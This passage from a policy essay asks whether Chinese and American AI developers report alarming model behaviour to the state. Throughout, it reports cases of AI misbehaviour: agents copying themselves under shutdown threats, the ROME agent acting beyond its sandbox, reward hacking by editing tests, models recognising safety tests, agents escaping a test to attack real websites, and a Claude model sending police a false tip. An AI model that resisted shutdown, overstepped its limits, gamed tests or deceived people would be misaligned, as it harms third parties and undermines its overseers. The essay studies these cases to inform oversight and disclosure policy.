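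## What Chinese AI developers and testers have disclosed

Chinese developers have no clear legal duty to report what an unreleased model does in testing, so they largely decide for themselves what to disclose. They publish little about most of their models, although a few Chinese researchers have described alarming behaviour in some detail. It is much harder to find out what companies tell regulators in private.

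### Counting published safety results

The SemiAnalysis survey is the broadest count of what Chinese developers publish. It covers nine companies, which China Economic Review lists as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The middle two rows of the table were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
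|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, but not available at launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some other safety disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Total | 857 | 100% |

Counting only results that match a specific model makes sense, because a company's general assurance that it tests its products gives users no information about any one of them. But this rule makes the percentage depend on how companies divide their models into releases. Suppose a developer launches five versions of a model that differ only in size, and publishes a safety result for the largest. If each version counts as a release, the developer scores 20 per cent, even though it has reported on the version most likely to be dangerous. The count also gives an obscure model from 2021 the same weight as a chatbot that millions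 of people use today.

SemiAnalysis could not see what companies had told regulators. The 813 would therefore include any chatbot whose developer filed a security assessment with the CAC but published nothing, as well as any model that a company released only for download and never tested.

A published safety result also differs from a report that something went wrong. Most safety tests produce a score, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, and a developer could publish one for every release without ever mentioning that a model had lied to its engineers. The count is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually have no results from the developer to check when a model comes out, but very weak evidence about concealment.

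### Grades for risk disclosure and whistleblowing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examines fewer companies in more depth. It covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. A panel of seven experts, one based in Beijing, graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
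| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− |
| Overall | D− | D− | F |
| Answered the institute's survey | Yes | No | No |

The risk assessment grade partly reflects whether a company tests its best models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them before launch. The panel meant to judge companies on their actions rather than their promises, but it could give credit only for work it could see. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public material and the survey. A company that tested thoroughly but told only the CAC and didn't answer the survey could therefore get the same F as one that had tested nothing. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, so its panel may be applying a demanding standard.

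Low grades are not peculiar to a party-state. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall, and Mistral came last.

The panel found no clear channel for whistleblowers at any of the three Chinese companies, and told all three to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. The engineer with three odd transcripts could check such a policy to learn whom to approach if a manager wanted to drop the matter, and whether the company promised not to retaliate. The companies may have internal procedures that outsiders cannot read, but an engineer has less reason to trust a promise never made publicly, because breaking it would embarrass the company less.

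The panel also credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' propensity for misalignment (acting against their developer's intent), and Z.ai with having some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had commended China's binding rules on incident reporting, which they thought gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

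That praise was for upward reporting, which an index of public documents usually misses. An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) let companies answer "regulator-only notification" if their policy was to tell a regulator promptly about an incident. One company gave that answer, while others had no written requirement to notify any outside body. The companies' public documents might not show this difference.

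### What laboratories and companies have reported

Some Chinese researchers have published findings that officials might have preferred to withhold. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages. The laboratory tested for misuse, deception and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. The newsletter Import AI judged the report's findings similar to those of Western laboratories. In a separate study of 21 models, the laboratory's researchers put AI agents under pressure, for example by threatening to shut them down. More than half showed a marked tendency to copy themselves without being asked.

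The laboratory risked little by publishing this. Most of the models belonged to other organisations, many of them foreign, and an unflattering result across 21 models does little to embarrass any one company. The researchers had also set up the situations themselves, so they were reporting an experiment rather than an accident.

The findings probably reached officials easily too. According to AI Safety in China, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired TC260's working group on AI safety since March 2026, and at its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". People who study alarming behaviour thus help to write the national standards. Their research gives the standards committee a separate source of general knowledge about AI, but it does not cover recent events inside particular companies.

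DeepSeek has written about the risk of reward hacking in its own models, which happens when a model in training finds a way to earn its reward without doing the intended work. For example, a model told to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests may edit the tests instead. In its 2025 report on the R1 model, DeepSeek explained that it had avoided using a second AI model to grade some answers because the model in training might learn to exploit the grader. An October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* included an item on how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking in agents.

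The admission also posed fairly little risk to DeepSeek's reputation. Reward hacking is a familiar problem for every leading developer, and DeepSeek described it along with its remedies, which makes the company look competent. It would be much harder for a company to look competent while disclosing an unexplained failure six weeks before a launch.

The most striking Chinese disclosure comes from a team affiliated with Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team built ROME, an AI agent trained to complete long tasks using software tools. ROME practised inside sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else. The team reported that during training, ROME took unauthorised actions that reached beyond its sandbox without being told to.

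When Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the researchers at first suspected an intruder or a configuration error. They could have settled for either explanation, but the traffic kept recurring, so they compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's own actions.

This admission was riskier than DeepSeek's because ROME was the team's own model, and the same report presents the software that ran its sandboxes as secure. A rival could cite the admission to dispute that security claim. No public penalty seems to have followed, so other researchers may have concluded that such candour is safe.

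The case is weaker evidence of candour under pressure. The alerts came from a security system outside the training software, so other people at the company probably already knew about the traffic, which would have made it difficult to hide. ROME was also a research project, so its researchers could gain professional credit from an unusual finding. That credit partly offsets the disadvantages of reporting in the earlier concealment model, but a product manager who has to explain a delayed launch does not receive it. The publication also does not show whether or when Alibaba told a regulator.

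These reports describe misbehaving models, so the argument from upward accountability fails in its strongest form, which holds that nobody in China would dare to do so. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were, so the reports cannot show what share Chinese developers disclose.

### CAICT's anonymous results

In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, assessed 15 open-source coding models from three companies. According to ChinAI, nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT judged the risk controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

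AI Safety in China gives some of the underlying results, which CAICT published in full that November. When people without expert knowledge asked the models for attack software, they got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used more advanced tricks. They resisted only 53.7 per cent of testers' requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

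A state-affiliated body therefore published bad news about three of China's best-known AI developers. But the figures measure how easily people could misuse the models, not whether the models deceive their developers. CAICT also left most of its results anonymous. It reported that the rate of harmful output from one "domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to manipulate it, but customers could not tell which model to avoid. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1, which it tested with Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba. They found sensitive content in 6 per cent of R1's reasoning.

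Anonymity keeps the public from knowing which model produced a result, but CAICT knows, and its parent, the industry ministry, can presumably ask. The result is less certain to reach the CAC, which approves public AI services. The CAC is separate from the ministry, and reports can stall between offices at the same level, as they did in Wuhan.

CAICT relies on an industry alliance to bring companies into its programme, and they are probably more willing to take part if bad results will not appear beside their names. In the concealment model, anonymity makes an honest report less damaging to whoever makes it. CAICT could have downloaded these 15 models without anyone's permission, so anonymity was less necessary for them. Anonymity also removes useful public pressure. In the experiment on Chinese factories, public complaints reduced violations far more than private ones did, even though regulators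 could already see the emission readings.

State bodies were much more open about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent created outside China. In February 2026 the industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning of "relatively high security risks" in some versions, according to AI Safety in China. The national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security issued public warnings in March, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on one of them more than 100,000 times. Officials had an urgent reason to name OpenClaw because it was spreading quickly among ordinary users. They may also have found it easier to do so because the warnings wouldn't embarrass a leading Chinese developer.

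CAICT's tests have begun to cover alarming model behaviour more directly, though coverage has been uneven. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included topics called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* says the published updates then narrowed, and the one for early 2025 covered only hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark that added deception, loss of control and model self-awareness.

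The first results of 2026 covered AI agents that run on devices such as phones. Many of these agents could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China said it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results. Companies register for these assessments and receive certificates, so a company that expects to do badly may not register.

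The government may eventually want a more general test. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. An engineer's three transcripts would not fall under either example.

### What outsiders can find in open weights

Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model privately, so the developer does not see the tests and cannot cut off a tester whose results it dislikes. Testers can also study the model's internal workings and keep the original version to compare with any corrected version the developer releases later.

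Testers can find rare failures more easily when they can run a model many times at low cost, provided they think of the right scenario. If a model misbehaves in three out of a thousand runs of a scenario, a tester who runs it 100 times has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. After 1,000 runs the chance is about 95 per cent. A developer that releases the weights is therefore less likely to keep such a failure secret, and in the concealment model a higher chance of discovery makes reporting first more attractive.

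Outsiders have already found many cases of misbehaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven AI agents on machine-learning tasks containing shortcuts that would produce a good score without a valid solution. The rate of reward hacking ranged from 20.8 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, an American model, and exceeded 50 per cent for five of the seven. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points on average, and it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate by 8.3 points. A customer who had read only DeepSeek's account of how it reduces reward hacking would not have expected that increase.

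The tasks were designed to tempt a model to cheat, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it cheats in ordinary use. Testers can also run such experiments on closed models through a paid service, as they did with Claude, so open weights are most useful when a developer would rather not have the test done.

Outside research has also found that Chinese models are learning to recognise safety tests, which makes all such tests harder to trust. Within a few months, the models went from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching American models at it, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the research to a laboratory called Neo Research and reports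 that it found the same ability in Kimi K2.6.

A model that can recognise a test can mislead outside testers as easily as its developer. Here the testers could read the model's reasoning, but a model that recognised the test without writing this down would be harder to catch.

Some of the outside testers are Chinese. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI works openly with Chinese officials and companies, and it evidently felt able to publish worsening results.

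Outsiders cannot learn from a model's open weights how it behaved before release. Someone who downloaded ROME's weights could not have reconstructed the firewall alerts from its training, and if the team had deleted the logs, no outsider would have known what to look for. Outsiders also cannot see how a company uses a model internally, where it may have access to confidential code and more freedom to act than a public chatbot has. They also cannot test an unreleased model, such as that of the engineer whose launch is six weeks away.

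Some important models are never released openly. Alibaba has kept the weights of its most capable Qwen models private since late 2025, so outsiders can test them only through a service the company controls. When a developer does release weights, outsiders may discover a problem too late to contain it, because a company can suspend a faulty chatbot within minutes but cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

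### Is there a known case of concealment from the state?

No publicly documented case shows a Chinese developer concealing alarming model behaviour from the state. The 813 releases without a safety disclosure do not count as such cases, because the survey does not show that the companies knew of alarming behaviour or had a duty to report it.

The closest documented parallel to an unreported AI safety failure is Alibaba Cloud's failure to report the Log4j flaw, which was in ordinary software. The reported escape of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did involve model behaviour, but nothing published shows what Moonshot knew beforehand or what it told the CAC.

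The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that concealment is rare. If, hypothetically, Chinese developers had hidden 20 such incidents and each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 36 per cent chance that none had. A regulator that discovered a concealed incident might also punish the company privately, particularly if the failure embarrassed an industry the government wants to promote.

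There is equally little public evidence that developers routinely report alarming behaviour upward. The CAC publishes the names of the services it has registered, but not any concerns that companies have shared with it. Proving concealment would probably require comparing a company's own dated record of the behaviour with a later answer in which the company left it out when replying to a regulator. Hardly anyone outside the company and the regulator would ever be able to see both documents.

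## Whether the record carries over to AI: expert argument and comparison

No documented case shows a Chinese developer hiding alarming model behaviour from the state, so people who expect one have to argue from other disasters. The best-known such argument is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The article argues that the danger of AI accidents is greater in China than anywhere else.

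### The argument from past disasters

Drexel and Kelley open with the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which they describe as a failure of simple safety measures that an authoritarian government then made worse. They give four reasons to expect something similar from Chinese AI.

| Claim about China | Evidence they offer |
|---|---|
| People and companies worry too little about AI's risks | In a 2022 survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans |
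| Censorship produces "disaster amnesia", so nobody has to learn from accidents | Poisoned infant formula in 2008, a high-speed train collision in 2011 |
| The government pushes new technology too fast | The Great Leap Forward and its famine, a rocket that hit a town in 1996 |
| Officials hide bad news from superiors, and small accidents grow | The same famine, HIV spread through blood sales in the 1990s, SARS, COVID-19 |

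Only the claim about officials concerns upward reporting. The others are about how likely an accident is and whether anyone learns from it. Drexel and Kelley extend this record to AI in one sentence, saying they see "no reason to expect anything different".

Drexel and Kelley answer two objections. The first is that China regulates AI heavily. They reply that much of the regulation exists to keep companies obedient and suppress information that threatens the regime. The second is that China is too far behind to build anything dangerous. They reply that engineers can copy an advanced model and strip out its safety features. This objection is much weaker now that Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Drexel and Kelley also concede that the United States, as the leader, faces a high risk of damaging failures of its own.

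Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, cites a newer survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, again against 35 per cent of Americans. Wang warns against taking this optimism at face value, because the state censors criticism of its AI plans. Public opinion is also a poor guide to what an engineer will do with three odd transcripts.

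"Disaster amnesia" describes the Chinese public better than it describes Chinese officials. After SARS the government built a national reporting system, and after the Wuhan outbreak it rewrote its health laws. The reporting system failed when it was most needed, but building it shows that officials had not forgotten SARS. Censors also have little reason to hide American accidents, and Chinese developers can learn from them.

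The claim about haste has better support. According to Lee, the government wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and local officials have their own reasons to show progress. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks Americans were debating. But American developers are racing too, so haste distinguishes China less clearly than Drexel and Kelley suggest.

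Drexel has since repeated the argument in two CNAS reports. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), written with Caleb Withers, warned of an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would originate in China. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) went further and suggested that outcompeting China might do more for safety than limited diplomatic agreements. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley among writers whose talk of an arms race helps justify abandoning long-established limits on acceptable risk. This criticism fits the 2025 CNAS report better than the original article, which urged American companies to strengthen their own safety work.

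### Are developers placed like local officials?

Hospital directors in Wuhan owed their jobs to the city, whose leaders could expect blame for an outbreak. An AI engineer works for a private company, can leave for a rival, and doesn't depend on a Party committee for the next job.

Founders are more exposed. Wang describes how the authorities barred executives of the Chinese AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to the American company Meta. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for years after criticising financial regulators. A founder could learn from such cases to hide a failure, or to report it before officials heard about it from someone else. Ma and the Manus executives got into trouble for seeming too independent, so a founder who wanted to look obedient might well report early if officials made clear that they wanted to know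 about failures.

The officials who deal with a developer may not want to hear bad news about its models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Local governments give AI companies office space and some computing power, and both local and central governments want shares in start-ups. DeepSeek is already partly state-owned. If a city owns part of a developer, the city loses money and its leaders lose a claim to innovation when the developer withdraws a model. Their incentive to conceal bad news then starts to resemble that of Wuhan's leaders in January 2020. But companies that plan to expand abroad often resist state ownership, so this will be true of only some developers.

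Graylin and colleagues also heard that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Regulators care mainly about whether a model's output breaks content rules. Lee similarly says that developers worry most about politically sensitive output because it can put their future business at risk.

If that is right, ignorance may be a bigger problem than concealment. A company that tests only for what the regulator asks about may never produce the three transcripts. It can then submit a complete and honest file that contains no warning. Heavier penalties for concealment would not change this, so the regulator would have to ask for different tests. DeepSeek may be an exception, since Lee cites a report that it evaluates its models for the most serious risks without publishing the results.

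Some of the people Graylin and colleagues spoke to said American chip restrictions left laboratories with too little computing power for safety tests. These people would benefit from an end to the restrictions, and a laboratory that got more chips might use them all for training.

### How visible is a failure?

A model that lies in three out of a thousand test runs is harder to notice than an epidemic, which fills hospitals and crosses borders, or a county's missed target, which leaves a gap in a table that someone is expecting. Outsiders have a better chance of noticing once a model acts outside the company. In July 2026, agents made by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with the help of a Chinese open-weight model.

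The speed of an accident matters as well as its visibility. Drexel and Kelley illustrate AI accidents with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes, and with NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread around the world. In accidents like these, the damage is public before any official has time to hide it. A three-week delay in reporting can ruin the response to an epidemic, but it would hardly affect the response to a crash that ends within hours.

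A warning from a test months earlier might prevent such an accident, but those months are also when the evidence is easiest to hide. The history of Chinese disasters offers less guidance about this period, because in both SARS and Wuhan officials hid something that was already making people ill. A closer precedent would be an engineer who had doubts about a dam before it was full. Drexel and Kelley's examples are nearly all of cover-ups after the harm had started, so they support a prediction about the weeks after an AI accident better than one about the months before it.

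### Would Beijing want to know?

President Xi has said that he wants warning of problems with AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American non-profit worried about advanced AI, quotes his July 2026 call for "early warning and emergency response systems". The memo collects statements that show China's willingness to cooperate, so it does not show how often officials say the opposite.

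Chinese scientists can warn about AI and keep their standing. Andrew Yao, one of the country's most eminent computer scientists, said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". He helps lead China's AI safety institute with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who have voiced similar fears. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift in how China's AI community discusses safety, and a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of the new institute found more concrete discussion of catastrophic risk, even as the government relied on AI for economic growth. Thorbecke reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy".

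Kelley took a gloomier view in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, conducted by Joe Webster soon after the article appeared. She said that few people in China spoke out about AI's dangers, and that whistleblowers had essentially no protection and could expect a great backlash and little effect. Her claim that few people speak out is now out of date, but Drexel's doubt, in the same interview, about how much influence such people have still applies. Lee thinks the Chinese specialists who study these risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

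The warnings that have helped careers are also general. A professor who says that future models may deceive people embarrasses nobody in particular, but an engineer who reports transcripts of a model doing so embarrasses a manager, a company and perhaps a mayor. The state is much less tolerant of criticism of its own use of AI. Wang recounts that after the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about surveillance and a proposed national online identification system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. A failure in a police system would therefore be harder to report than the same failure in a shopping assistant. Doubts about waste are safer, since officials themselves have warned against "disorderly competition and blind expansion" in AI, as quoted by the Jamestown Foundation.

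Officials may also disagree about which news counts as alarming. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six categories of AI risk in a signed essay. According to Lee, he put political security first and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report on the threat from Chinese AI, concludes that China's rules are an instrument of political control and not about safety in the Western sense. That goes too far, because the latest official framework precisely describes models that deceive their evaluators. But a regulator trained to look for forbidden content may file the three transcripts under "minor errors" without meaning to hide them.

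Beijing's interest in hearing warnings may also change with its confidence. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that the government favours growth when it feels behind in AI and control when it feels strong. If so, a warning about a leading company would be least welcome when China was trying hardest to catch up, which is also when developers would be most tempted to cut corners.

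### Pulling the plug

Many people in Beijing think a rogue AI would be manageable. According to the Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the likely response would be to cut the power, black out the internet and round up the people responsible. This confidence has some basis. Wang, a critic of the system, accepts that Beijing can move quickly to restrict AI products it considers harmful. Remler points out that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the Party.

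But the authorities can shut down a failing model only after someone tells them about the failure. If that news takes three weeks to arrive and officials need one hour to shut down the data centre, cutting the hour to ten minutes would hardly speed up the response. The officials also need to know which model has failed and where it is running. An unreleased model is not on the CAC's register of public services. If a developer has published a model's weights, copies may be running on thousands of computers, many of them abroad.

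The threat to round up those responsible could make the three weeks longer, because the same engineers and managers would have to report the problem.

Beijing might instead hear from Washington through the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026. Thorbecke doubts that the channel would work in a crisis. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the Pentagon tried to call its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, but Beijing declined. Such a channel also carries news only after something has gone wrong, and Thorbecke would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly.

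### What American developers disclose, and how late

Developers outside party-states do not answer to a Party committee, but they still have reason to fear investors, lawsuits and rivals. The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more about its failures than most developers, and its record shows how much can go wrong despite that disclosure.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

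Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains how the sensitive form came to be sent to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a page about an unsolved killing and wrote to the police that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not filling in forms.

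The tip was dated 18 July. The police system flagged it as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and the public heard about it almost 12 weeks after the event. It is not publicly known how much of the delay passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. If nearly all of it did, the company was unaware of the problem for most of that time rather than concealing it. Either way, a false statement in a murder case went uncorrected for two months in a country with a free press and no ruling party, because nobody outside the company had any reason to look for it.

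Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It left the organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Readers of China's anonymous test results similarly lack identifying details. But the press was free to choose its own emphasis. Anthropic's title mentions only "unintended model actions", while a headline a day later gave the most embarrassing part, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026).

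More serious incidents had come out over the summer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. One Claude model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another uploaded a malicious software package. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* illustrates how hard such cases are to find, even for a developer that has all the records and is searching them. In a follow-up report, Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned, said that Claude had never tried to conceal the evidence, and released one of the transcripts.

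A company that cared only about avoiding blame would not have published all this. Anthropic may believe in openness, but its incentives also differed from those of an official in Wuhan. The victims were outsiders who might have discovered the attacks themselves, and OpenAI's escape was already in the news. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful developer, so candour has some commercial value. None of these incentives applies to a failure that stays inside the company.

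### Outside reviewers and withheld evidence

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They worked from an internal version, which was longer than the one Anthropic published. They agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

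Readers cannot check that judgement because they cannot see the examples. Without the review, though, they would have had a more favourable picture of the monitoring and no reason to doubt it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it but did neither, although METR made small wording changes after hearing the company's comments.

Anthropic used its power to redact more freely the following month. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Commercial secrecy can keep a useful warning from other developers, as state secrecy kept Guangdong's warning from other provinces in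 2003, but in this case METR's readers can be told that material was removed.

METR has also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

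METR had better access for its two November publications than for the October review. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. China has proposed nothing similar, according to The Straits Times, although its standards let developers commission outside assessments.

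Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies do not yet make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Even with good access, an auditor would have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and the model may have learned in training how to pass the tests that exist. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that many people can argue over it. That would help with doubtful cases like the three transcripts, which one reviewer could easily misjudge.

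### Resignations, courts and reporting laws

An American employee who loses an internal argument can resign and speak publicly. Thorbecke mentions an Anthropic researcher who did so in 2026, warning that the people who build advanced AI believe it could "kill us all" within a decade. Anthropic also raised existential dangers with investors in the prospectus for its share offering, where omitting a serious risk can lead to lawsuits.

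Courts can force companies to disclose information they would not volunteer. Wang notes that American parents have sued AI companies over their children's suicides, and in such cases the parents' lawyers can demand internal documents. The prospect of a lawsuit makes a hidden failure more likely to be discovered, but it also makes admitting the failure more expensive, and a cautious company lawyer may advise engineers to put less in writing.

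California has gone furthest in requiring reports about behaviour like that in the three transcripts. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed.

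A manager who wanted to stay silent could still argue that the law doesn't require a report. It covers the deception only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Three lies about a forbidden tool might not meet that standard. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a leading developer could easily afford. But the manager would have to consider a rule that explicitly covers this kind of deception, and Chinese law does not yet have one.

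The Californian law also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the state's attorney general or their own superiors, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. Someone with only a suspicion may get less protection than a Chinese doctor who reports a suspected outbreak that turns out to be a false alarm.

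The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines serious incidents mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so, like China's incident rules, it would probably not cover the transcripts. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the Act. They let employees report directly to an authority, and they protect employees whose reports turn out to be wrong if they had reasonable grounds for them.

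### The same transcripts in two cities

Suppose one engineer finds the three transcripts in San Francisco and another in Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. Both have managers who want to launch in six weeks and can plausibly call the result an artefact of the test. Both companies regard the transcripts as confidential. The two managers might well behave the same way during the first week, because nothing about their situation at that stage depends on who governs the country.

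If the manager drops the matter, the two engineers have different options. The engineer in San Francisco can use an anonymous channel, write to the attorney general, speak to an outside reviewer if the company has one, or resign and call a reporter. Any of these may fail, but no single person can block them all. The engineer in Hangzhou can call the CAC's hotline, but the newspapers answer to the Party, the courts are not independent of it, and the city may own shares in the company. Wang adds that the government has dismantled most of the independent groups that might have taken up the engineer's case. Either engineer's employer can end their career, but the state can also stop the engineer in Hangzhou from leaving the country.

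A party-state has an advantage once an official takes the report seriously. Chinese rules entitle the authorities to a model's training data and parameters, according to Remler, and the company cannot realistically refuse. California's law lets officials receive a report and seek a fine, but not switch the model off. An engineer in Hangzhou who reached the right person in Beijing might therefore get a dangerous model stopped sooner than an engineer in San Francisco could. But the report would first have to get past a manager, a city government and a provincial office, any of which could decide that three bad runs in a thousand were not worth mentioning.
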